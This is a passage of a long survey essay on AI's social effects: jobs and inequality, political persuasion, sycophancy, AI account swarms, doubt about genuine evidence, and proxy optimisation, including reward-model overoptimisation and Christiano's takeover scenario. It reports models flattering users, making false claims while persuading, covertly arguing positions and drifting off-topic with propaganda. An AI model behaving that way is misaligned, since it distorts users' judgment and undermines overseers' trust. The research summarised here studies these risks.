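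Fewer jobs in exposed occupations need not mean more unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study the summer of 2026, when many had expected graduates to struggle. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job did not change the result. The survey covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect. Both findings could also be correct, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and manages a shop instead works outside the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. That person may earn less for many years, which neither study measures.

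Estimates for office work as a whole are even less certain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did between 2005 and 2019. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. However, a trend from before the pandemic is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI, and the researchers mention interest rates and the end of a hiring boom as other possible causes.

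International evidence points to a wider employment gap between senior and junior staff more than to a loss of junior jobs. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and compares the foreign branches of companies that adopted generative AI with similar branches of companies that did not. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce in the adopting companies, mainly because those companies employed more senior people rather than fewer juniors. In the American payroll data, by contrast, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in both relative and absolute terms.

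### Whether growth is making up for it

In the worked example, the poorer half were better off only because output doubled. AI has not yet raised output by anything close to that. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026), an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The increase is small because the country imports most of the equipment. With the accompanying stock market boom included, he estimates that GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. He obtained these figures by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom, and he warns that it is only one model.

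The estimate covers extra spending and deliberately excludes productivity gains. Furman thinks such gains are beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that AI's effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far. They attribute the recent improvement in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

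About half of the gain in Furman's estimate comes from the stock market. Higher share prices make shareholders wealthier, and their spending then creates the extra jobs. Wealth inequality may therefore be growing well before AI has much effect on wages. It could shrink again if share prices fall, and Furman expects that a crash would also erase much of the added growth.

### Poor countries and the demand for cheap labour

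Countries short of capital and expertise have often grown by selling low-wage work. Bales notes that falling demand for human work could therefore hurt many developing countries especially badly, a point he takes from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If software can answer a customer's questions for less than it costs to employ someone in Manila, low wages there are no longer an advantage. The money goes instead to the software's supplier, most likely in the United States or China, which develop most of the advanced models. A government can tax the winners from automation to help the losers when both live in the same country, but the Philippine government has little power to tax a company in California.

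Call centres are the most direct test so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide call-centre employment at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no earlier quarter in figures going back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office jobs, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

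Among workers in middle-income countries who left their jobs for other work, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. Revelio Labs also cites research by the International Labour Organization showing that the exposed jobs in poorer countries, though few, are often the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people steady work.

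The Philippines does not fit this pattern so far. Its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The Straits Times reports that the wider outsourcing industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but this may simply correct an optimistic forecast. A shrinking global industry can still grow in one country if companies move the remaining work to wherever it is cheapest. The Philippine figures also end in 2025, whereas the steepest fall in Revelio's data came in the most recent quarter. Proposed American restrictions on overseas call centres could reduce Philippine employment for reasons unrelated to AI.

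Unequal adoption could widen the gap between countries even if nobody loses a job. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries. Poorer countries would therefore avoid some of the disruption but also miss some of the benefits. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper from 2025, considered these differences in exposure along with countries' preparedness and access to data and technology. It concluded that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, and that better preparation and access would probably not close the gap completely.

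These are projections from a model, not measurements, and they describe a relative loss. Suppose average incomes are $60,000 in a rich country and $3,000 in a poor one, and AI adds 10% to the first and 4% to the second. Both countries gain, and average income in the rich one goes from 20 times that in the poor one to about 21 times. This change is small compared with the existing gap. Losing an export industry that employs over a million people would hurt a single country much more than slower adoption on this scale.

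### Cheap expertise, and the difference between helping and replacing

AI could plausibly narrow inequality both within and between countries. Much inequality exists because expertise is scarce. Doctors and lawyers earn a lot partly because few people can do their work, and poor people often go without their services for the same reason. The economist David Autor has argued that AI could let people with less training do some of the work that now requires an elite professional. A nurse with a good AI diagnostic tool could handle cases that currently go to a doctor. The nurse might earn more and the doctor less, and more patients would get treatment. The benefit could be greatest in poor countries, where people often have no access to a specialist.

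The customer-support study fits this argument well, since inexperienced agents gained the most. But the argument contains separate claims about people as workers and as patients or customers. The nurse earns more only if the clinic still needs a nurse. If AI could examine and diagnose the patient and arrange treatment by itself, the patient would still benefit but the nurse would not. AGI might therefore give poor people much better services while taking away the wages they use to pay for everything else.

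Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework helps explain why studies of AI assistants are a poor guide to what happens when AI replaces workers, because it distinguishes between making people better at their tasks and giving those tasks to machines. The customer-support experiment kept a person in every chat, so it measured the first effect and excluded most of the second. However, novices gained because the software had learned some of the best agents' skills, and an employer could use the same ability to replace them.

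The payroll study is more relevant because it separates occupations where people use AI as a substitute from those where they use it as a complement. But it too describes an economy where most work still needs people and someone who misses out on one job can usually find another, whereas with AGI there might be few other jobs.

Stable wages today would offer little reassurance, because in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario wages rise during the first years, as they do under business as usual, and then collapse. Economists may learn more from watching whether companies give new kinds of work to people or to software. If software does the new tasks from the start, workers will have lost the main thing that kept the labour share from falling during earlier waves of automation.

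## Shared facts, trust and political division

The claim that AGI would amplify existing social harms also covers political division. People use that phrase for at least three things:

- Policy disagreement is the distance between people's views about what a government should do, such as how much it should tax.
- Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between political groups. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warm they feel towards the other side, from 0 to 100.
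- The loss of common facts happens when people no longer trust any of the same sources, so they cannot settle even a factual question such as who won an election.

Political disagreement and mutual dislike can change independently. Neighbours may disagree about taxes and still like each other, while two parties with similar policies may hate each other. Disagreement alone is not clearly a harm, because elections exist to settle it.

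AI could affect shared facts, trust and political division by persuading people cheaply, filling public debate with fake participants, agreeing with whoever is using it, or making genuine evidence easy to dismiss. The next section covers another possible cause, social media feeds that rank posts by engagement.

### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest study of AI persuasion. British adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers collected 76,977 responses on a 100-point scale of agreement. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion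 41% further than a 200-word message it had written, and about two-fifths of their effect remained a month later.

Tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people fear AI will do, made little difference. Giving the models personal information, such as a person's initial opinion and reasons, moved opinion by only 0.43 points more on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The number of factual claims mattered more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could.

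The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, mostly with another AI model, 81% were accurate. But the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to use a lot of information. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be false. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may not have enough accurate ones to use.

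A study in Nature the same month tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Models that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims.

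Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the results measure support for a candidate rather than vote choice, and a voter who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

It is also unclear whether this kind of persuasion would increase policy disagreement. The chatbots in the Nature study had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. If both sides' chatbots reached equal numbers of opponents, the two sides might move closer together. Disagreement would grow if people mostly talked to chatbots that supported their own side. The damage to shared facts is clearer, because two neighbours could each hear twenty claims that included a different set of six false ones.

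Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but it increased signing mainly among those who already did. AI could therefore bring opinions closer together while making committed supporters more active. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and the experiments did not measure how signers felt about the other side.

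### How often people would have these conversations

These experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

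Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by about one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

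The main reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Participants who did receive the arguments still changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Participants also rated the covertly persuasive assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

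The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If that effect faded as quickly as the effects in the British study, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, still four times the covert effect.

Political conversations also seem to be uncommon outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, just before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and under 6% touched on politics or social issues. A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but users might notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and newspapers soon reported it.

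The study could overstate or understate AI's political influence. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so an election might be harder to influence. But a company could train a model to be persuasive, which works better than only instructing it to be, and people may come to discuss politics with AI more often.

Evidence from recent elections also suggests that AI has had small effects so far. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and thought that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, argues that AI is nowhere near deciding elections, and worries more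 about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. This evidence is indirect because it concerns what people saw and how campaigns usually work, not how the same elections would have gone without AI.

### Automated accounts that imitate public opinion

AI can also influence people who never choose to talk to it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, remember past exchanges, and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could give each account its own style and posting schedule, test which messages worked, and adapt within minutes.

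People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. This is sensible when those others think independently. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if one operator controls all eleven accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the operator's opinion alone. Readers who cannot tell such accounts from independent people will trust them too much.

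A swarm could worsen all three kinds of division. It could tell different communities different stories, leaving them with fewer facts in common. Coordinated abuse could drive journalists and politicians out of public life and make each side think the other is full of bullies. It could also make an extreme policy look popular, which might draw some people towards it. But an operator who wanted everyone to support the same policy would be trying to reduce disagreement, though dishonestly.

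Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms choose and moderate posts, and they do not measure a swarm's effect on public opinion. In their main historical example, a Russian organisation used fake Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could run such campaigns faster and at lower cost than people did. Even a thousand times as many posts would achieve little, though, if the same 1% of users saw them. AI agents might reach more people by studying social networks and joining the communities they target, but platforms have commercial reasons to stop fake accounts from driving users away.

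### Assistants that agree with everyone

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much, partly because training rewards answers that people like. It can occur without anyone trying to spread propaganda, and it can affect any conversation in which someone wants an opinion.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

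They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right than those who used a less agreeable one, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the two experiments about imaginary quarrels, conviction was 43% and 62% higher, and willingness to repair the relationship was 21% and 28% lower. Participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again.

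The experiments compared a sycophantic AI with a less agreeable one, so some of the gap may come from the less agreeable AI making people more willing to apologise rather than the sycophantic one making them less willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, sycophancy had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others.

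Sycophancy has a clearer effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts caused most of the change in opinion, while flattery mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

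*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how one-sided facts can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose a hidden rule allows any three rising numbers, and you guess that it allows only rising even numbers. A sycophantic assistant offers examples that fit your guess, such as 2-4-6 and 8-10-12. These examples also follow the real rule, so they reasonably make you more confident, but they can't reveal your mistake. An assistant that picked examples at random from the real rule would soon offer one that contradicts your guess, such as 3-7-8. In an experiment with a similar task, people who used an unmodified chatbot became more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

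Two people with opposite views of immigration could each become more certain in the same way, using accurate statistics. They would then disagree more and share fewer facts. The evidence about hostility is weaker because most of it concerns private quarrels, and someone who becomes less willing to apologise to a sister might not think any worse of people who vote differently.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

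Fake evidence can do damage even if it fools nobody. Suppose real videos show ten politicians taking bribes, and forgers make one fake. Someone who believes every video will be right ten times out of eleven. If forgers make 90 fakes, that person will be right only one time in ten, and it makes sense to doubt all the videos, including the real ones. Corrupt politicians can then escape by calling the evidence fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

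This would mostly weaken people's agreement on basic facts. It could also increase hostility if people doubted only the evidence that embarrassed their own side, because each side would then think the other was lying about something obvious.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested on more than 15,000 Americans whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. The excuse won back some support when people had read a written report, but mostly failed when they had seen a video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the excuse may work better against video now.

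Schroeder and colleagues point out that some propagandists may want people to discover their fake accounts, because the discovery spreads doubt about everyone else. People may also dismiss real users as bots. But doubt could push people back towards professional journalists who check their material, and a country that trusted a few careful news organisations might share more facts than it does today, provided both sides trusted the same ones.

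### Using AI to reduce division

AI can also persuade people out of false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In the best-known trial, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a model then responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

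As with harmful persuasion, people may not choose to have these conversations. Someone who believes the government faked the Moon landings is unlikely to open an app to hear otherwise. Distrust is also an obstacle. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot correcting misconceptions about economics was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Warnings about biased AI could therefore make people less receptive to accurate corrections as well as to propaganda.

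Other experiments try to improve how people treat their opponents. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a heated online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy they were discussing. Many people probably want this from efforts to reduce division, because it makes disagreement more civil without telling anyone what to think.

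In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI system on small groups of British people. The system read each group's opinions on a political question, drafted a statement that the whole group might support, and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants had agreed to deliberate, which many angry partisans would not do.

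Talking to an AI that plays a political opponent may also help. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) studied 753 Democrats. Some spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that represented a Republican about environmental policy, while others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. Talking to the simulated Republican reduced hostility towards real Republicans, at least immediately afterwards. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarisation also fell when a chatbot from a person's own party disagreed with them, mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. A lower polarisation score therefore does not always mean that people like their opponents more.

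### From one conversation to a divided society

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a conversation. The changes in opinion would divide a society only if they lasted or recurred, survived contact with other people and sources, and pushed groups apart instead of moving everyone in one direction.

A rough calculation from the British study suggests that persuasion fades quickly unless it is repeated. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 9.4 points, and 40% of any change remains after each month. One such conversation every month would eventually move the person's opinion about 16 points from where it started. If the conversations stopped, only about one point would remain after three months. A propagandist would therefore have to keep reaching the same people, which the covert assistant in the American study could not do even when its users were paid to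 have ten conversations a week.

Sycophantic assistants are more likely to have a lasting effect, because people choose to return to them and each conversation reinforces the same opinion. They also push people with opposing views further apart. But the political experiments on sycophancy used brief conversations, and nobody knows whether users' certainty keeps growing over years or levels off after a few weeks. Users also hear from relatives, colleagues and the news, and events such as a tax rise or a lost job may affect their political views more than a chatbot does.

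The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes where this could lead if AI became far more persuasive. People would fear manipulation by other groups' AI, so they would let themselves and their children see only material that matched their own ideology. In the extreme case, society would split into completely isolated groups. Current research only partly supports this. People prefer chatbots that agree with them, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points to a model's effect on opinion. Better training methods might add more.

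Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, expects nearly the opposite. If a few models trained on similar material write much of what people read and replace some of the people they talk to, cultures may become more alike. This loss of diversity might even reduce disagreement over policy. Both predictions assume that people will regularly use AI to form their opinions. Which is more accurate may depend on whether the same model gives a socialist and a conservative the same answer.

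## Optimising measures that stand in for wellbeing

Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, police forces use recorded crimes as a proxy for safety, and social media companies use clicks as a proxy for what users value. The third claim is that AGI would be so good at improving these measures that it would damage the goals they stand for.

Most proxy measures are useful, at least until someone tries hard to raise them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later wording to Keith Hoskin and to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997. The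 law describes a tendency, and many targets do some good.

### How proxies fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms that people often treat as one. The mildest is imperfect correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Exam marks similarly reflect both knowledge and luck. If knowledge and luck vary equally and follow a bell curve, students who score 20 marks above average will typically owe 10 of those marks to luck. Choosing these students is still better than choosing at random, so the proxy is less useful than it appears but not harmful.

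Larger errors in a measure can make optimising it harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is damaging. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If such gaps are fairly common, the highest scores may be mostly error.

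A proxy can also stop working at extreme values. Height helps basketball players up to a point, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Nobody could have predicted this from data on players between 1.8 and 2.2 metres tall. Such failures are hard to foresee because the evidence for a proxy usually comes from the range in which it worked.

Deliberate gaming of a measure requires someone whose goal differs from that of the people who set it. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill. The reward gave them a reason to produce dead cobras without making the streets any safer.

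Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised for a proxy before quality starts to fall. They treated one AI grader's scores as the true measure of quality and trained other graders to imitate it. They then optimised a model's answers to score highly with the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the true scores rose at first and then fell. In the simplest version, the model writes many answers and the imitation picks the best. The true score then follows the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the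 formula might fail for models that could.

Whether a proxy fails depends on the measure, the setting and the options available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends testing a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face. This is difficult for AGI because nobody can yet apply that much pressure.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that machine learning could spread such failures through a whole society. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts with someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. This person can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The argument continues roughly as follows:

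1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and badly for others.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies.
3. Companies and governments already favour measurable goals, so they will use AI to increase profits or reduce reported crime.
4. Automated reasoning of this kind gains influence, and human discussion about what kind of future people want has less and less effect.
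5. People notice some of the damage and improve the proxies. But the economy becomes too complicated for them to keep up, and countries that slow down fall behind their rivals.

The persuasion experiments in the previous section support the first two steps. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure changes in opinion within minutes, and some methods that increased those changes also made the chatbots less accurate. But AI that pursues a simple measure can help people with goals that are hard to measure. Search engines rely heavily on measurable signals such as clicks, yet have made it much easier to find things out.

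The fourth step is more doubtful. A company that maximises new subscriptions by misleading people may lose those subscribers a year later, and competitors that provide something useful may do better. But these pressures restrain a company only when the damage it causes eventually hurts its own business. A factory, for example, can pollute a river for decades without losing customers.

Many readers thought Christiano was describing a gentle decline in which machines never use force. In the comments below the essay, he agreed that it was misleading in one respect, because the period it describes could be brief, perhaps around a year, before AI systems took control outright. He focused on that period because it was the last in which people could still prevent disaster. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He later explained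 that he had in mind systems that could understand the world in detail, not only narrow tools.

These clarifications make his scenario a path to AI takeover, but the third claim does not require a takeover. A society could sacrifice wellbeing to measurable targets for decades with humans still in charge. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the same discussion that such an intermediate state would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align later systems better and to reverse harms such as those from click-maximising feeds. That depends on whether the people who control the feeds want to reverse the harms.

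### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that pursuing an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a target that covers only some of them. They assume that:

- More of any attribute is better, other things being equal.
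- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The target leaves out at least one attribute and never changes.
- The robot keeps going until it has raised the target as far as possible.
- Moving too far in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than any standard one cares to set. Mathematicians call this condition compactness. It can hold when each attribute matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it there is.
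- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall a very long way before it reaches its minimum.

Their first result, which does not need the last two assumptions, is that every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum if the process settles down. This happens because the robot can keep giving up a little of any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and spend the resources on the target. The second result uses all the assumptions. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push wellbeing below any given level, however low.

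A small example shows why a proxy can look trustworthy for a long time. Suppose a country divides two units of resources between consumer goods (*a*), which its government measures, and time with friends and family (*b*), which it does not. The total value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

| *a* (measured) | *b* (unmeasured) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.79 |
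| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.96 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.41 |

Raising *a* from 0.2 to 1 increases value from 1.79 to 2.00, which gives the government good reason to trust its measure. Every further increase lowers value. People remain at least as well off as they were at the start until *a* reaches 1.8, but the last step then lowers value to 1.41, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the fall from the peak.

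The damage in this example is limited because *b* cannot go below zero. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, bases a general criticism on such cases. The theorem guarantees a loss only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and it may not be able to. Compactness also excludes any account of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a more modest condition, that the world today contains some of an omitted attribute and that any possible world with the minimum of it would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than when they started, though not without limit. The example meets this condition because no division with *b* at zero is worth more than 1.41.

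A poor country might not meet this condition. If it began with 0.4 units each of *a* and *b* and left its other resources idle, value would be 1.26. Even pursuing only *a* would then raise value to 1.41. This may be why pursuing economic growth looks more sensible where people are hungry than where they are short of time.

Removing the other assumptions also changes the result:

- If the target covers everything that matters and weighs it correctly, raising the target is simply an improvement.
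- If people never tire of *a*, there may be no conflict. With a value of 2*a* + *b*, putting everything into *a* is the best choice.
- If the robot must leave omitted attributes alone, every gain in the target is a real gain. But in the example all the resources are already in use, so *a* could not rise at all.
- If a law keeps *b* at 0.5 or more, the government can push *a* only to 1.5, and value ends at 1.93, above where it began. Somebody has to measure *b* at least roughly to enforce the law.
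- If people can revise the target at regular intervals, they can aim at whatever currently matters most for its cost and stop in time, which in the example means at *a* = 1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this last remedy works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Neth objects that to choose each new target, people must measure every attribute and how much it matters, and they used a proxy because they could not do this. He suggests stopping when things get worse instead. Even this can be hard, because the harm may appear late or have another cause.

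The theorem is about the long run and does not show how quickly the harm would come. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, link the harm more directly to capability. They study systems with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes, such as fewer power cuts, regardless of how they are achieved. In their model, random behaviour is harmless because an incompetent system cannot change much. A sufficiently competent system tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the example, a more capable system gets further down the table before anyone stops it. The main reason to doubt that the result describes what would happen is that real developers often revise their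 objectives.

### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a social media feed whose designers measure advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community wellbeing. Real feeds are probably the best evidence of what happens when software optimises a proxy on a large scale.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They asked each person to rate tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm and the most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's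 choices overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it chose, and those tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

The proxy therefore worked tolerably for most posts but badly for political ones, which people often react to even when they would rather not see them. The study did not test whether the extra hostility had lasting effects on anyone.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this more directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down people's feeds. People who saw fewer such posts became about 2.1 points warmer towards the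 other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare a two-point change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

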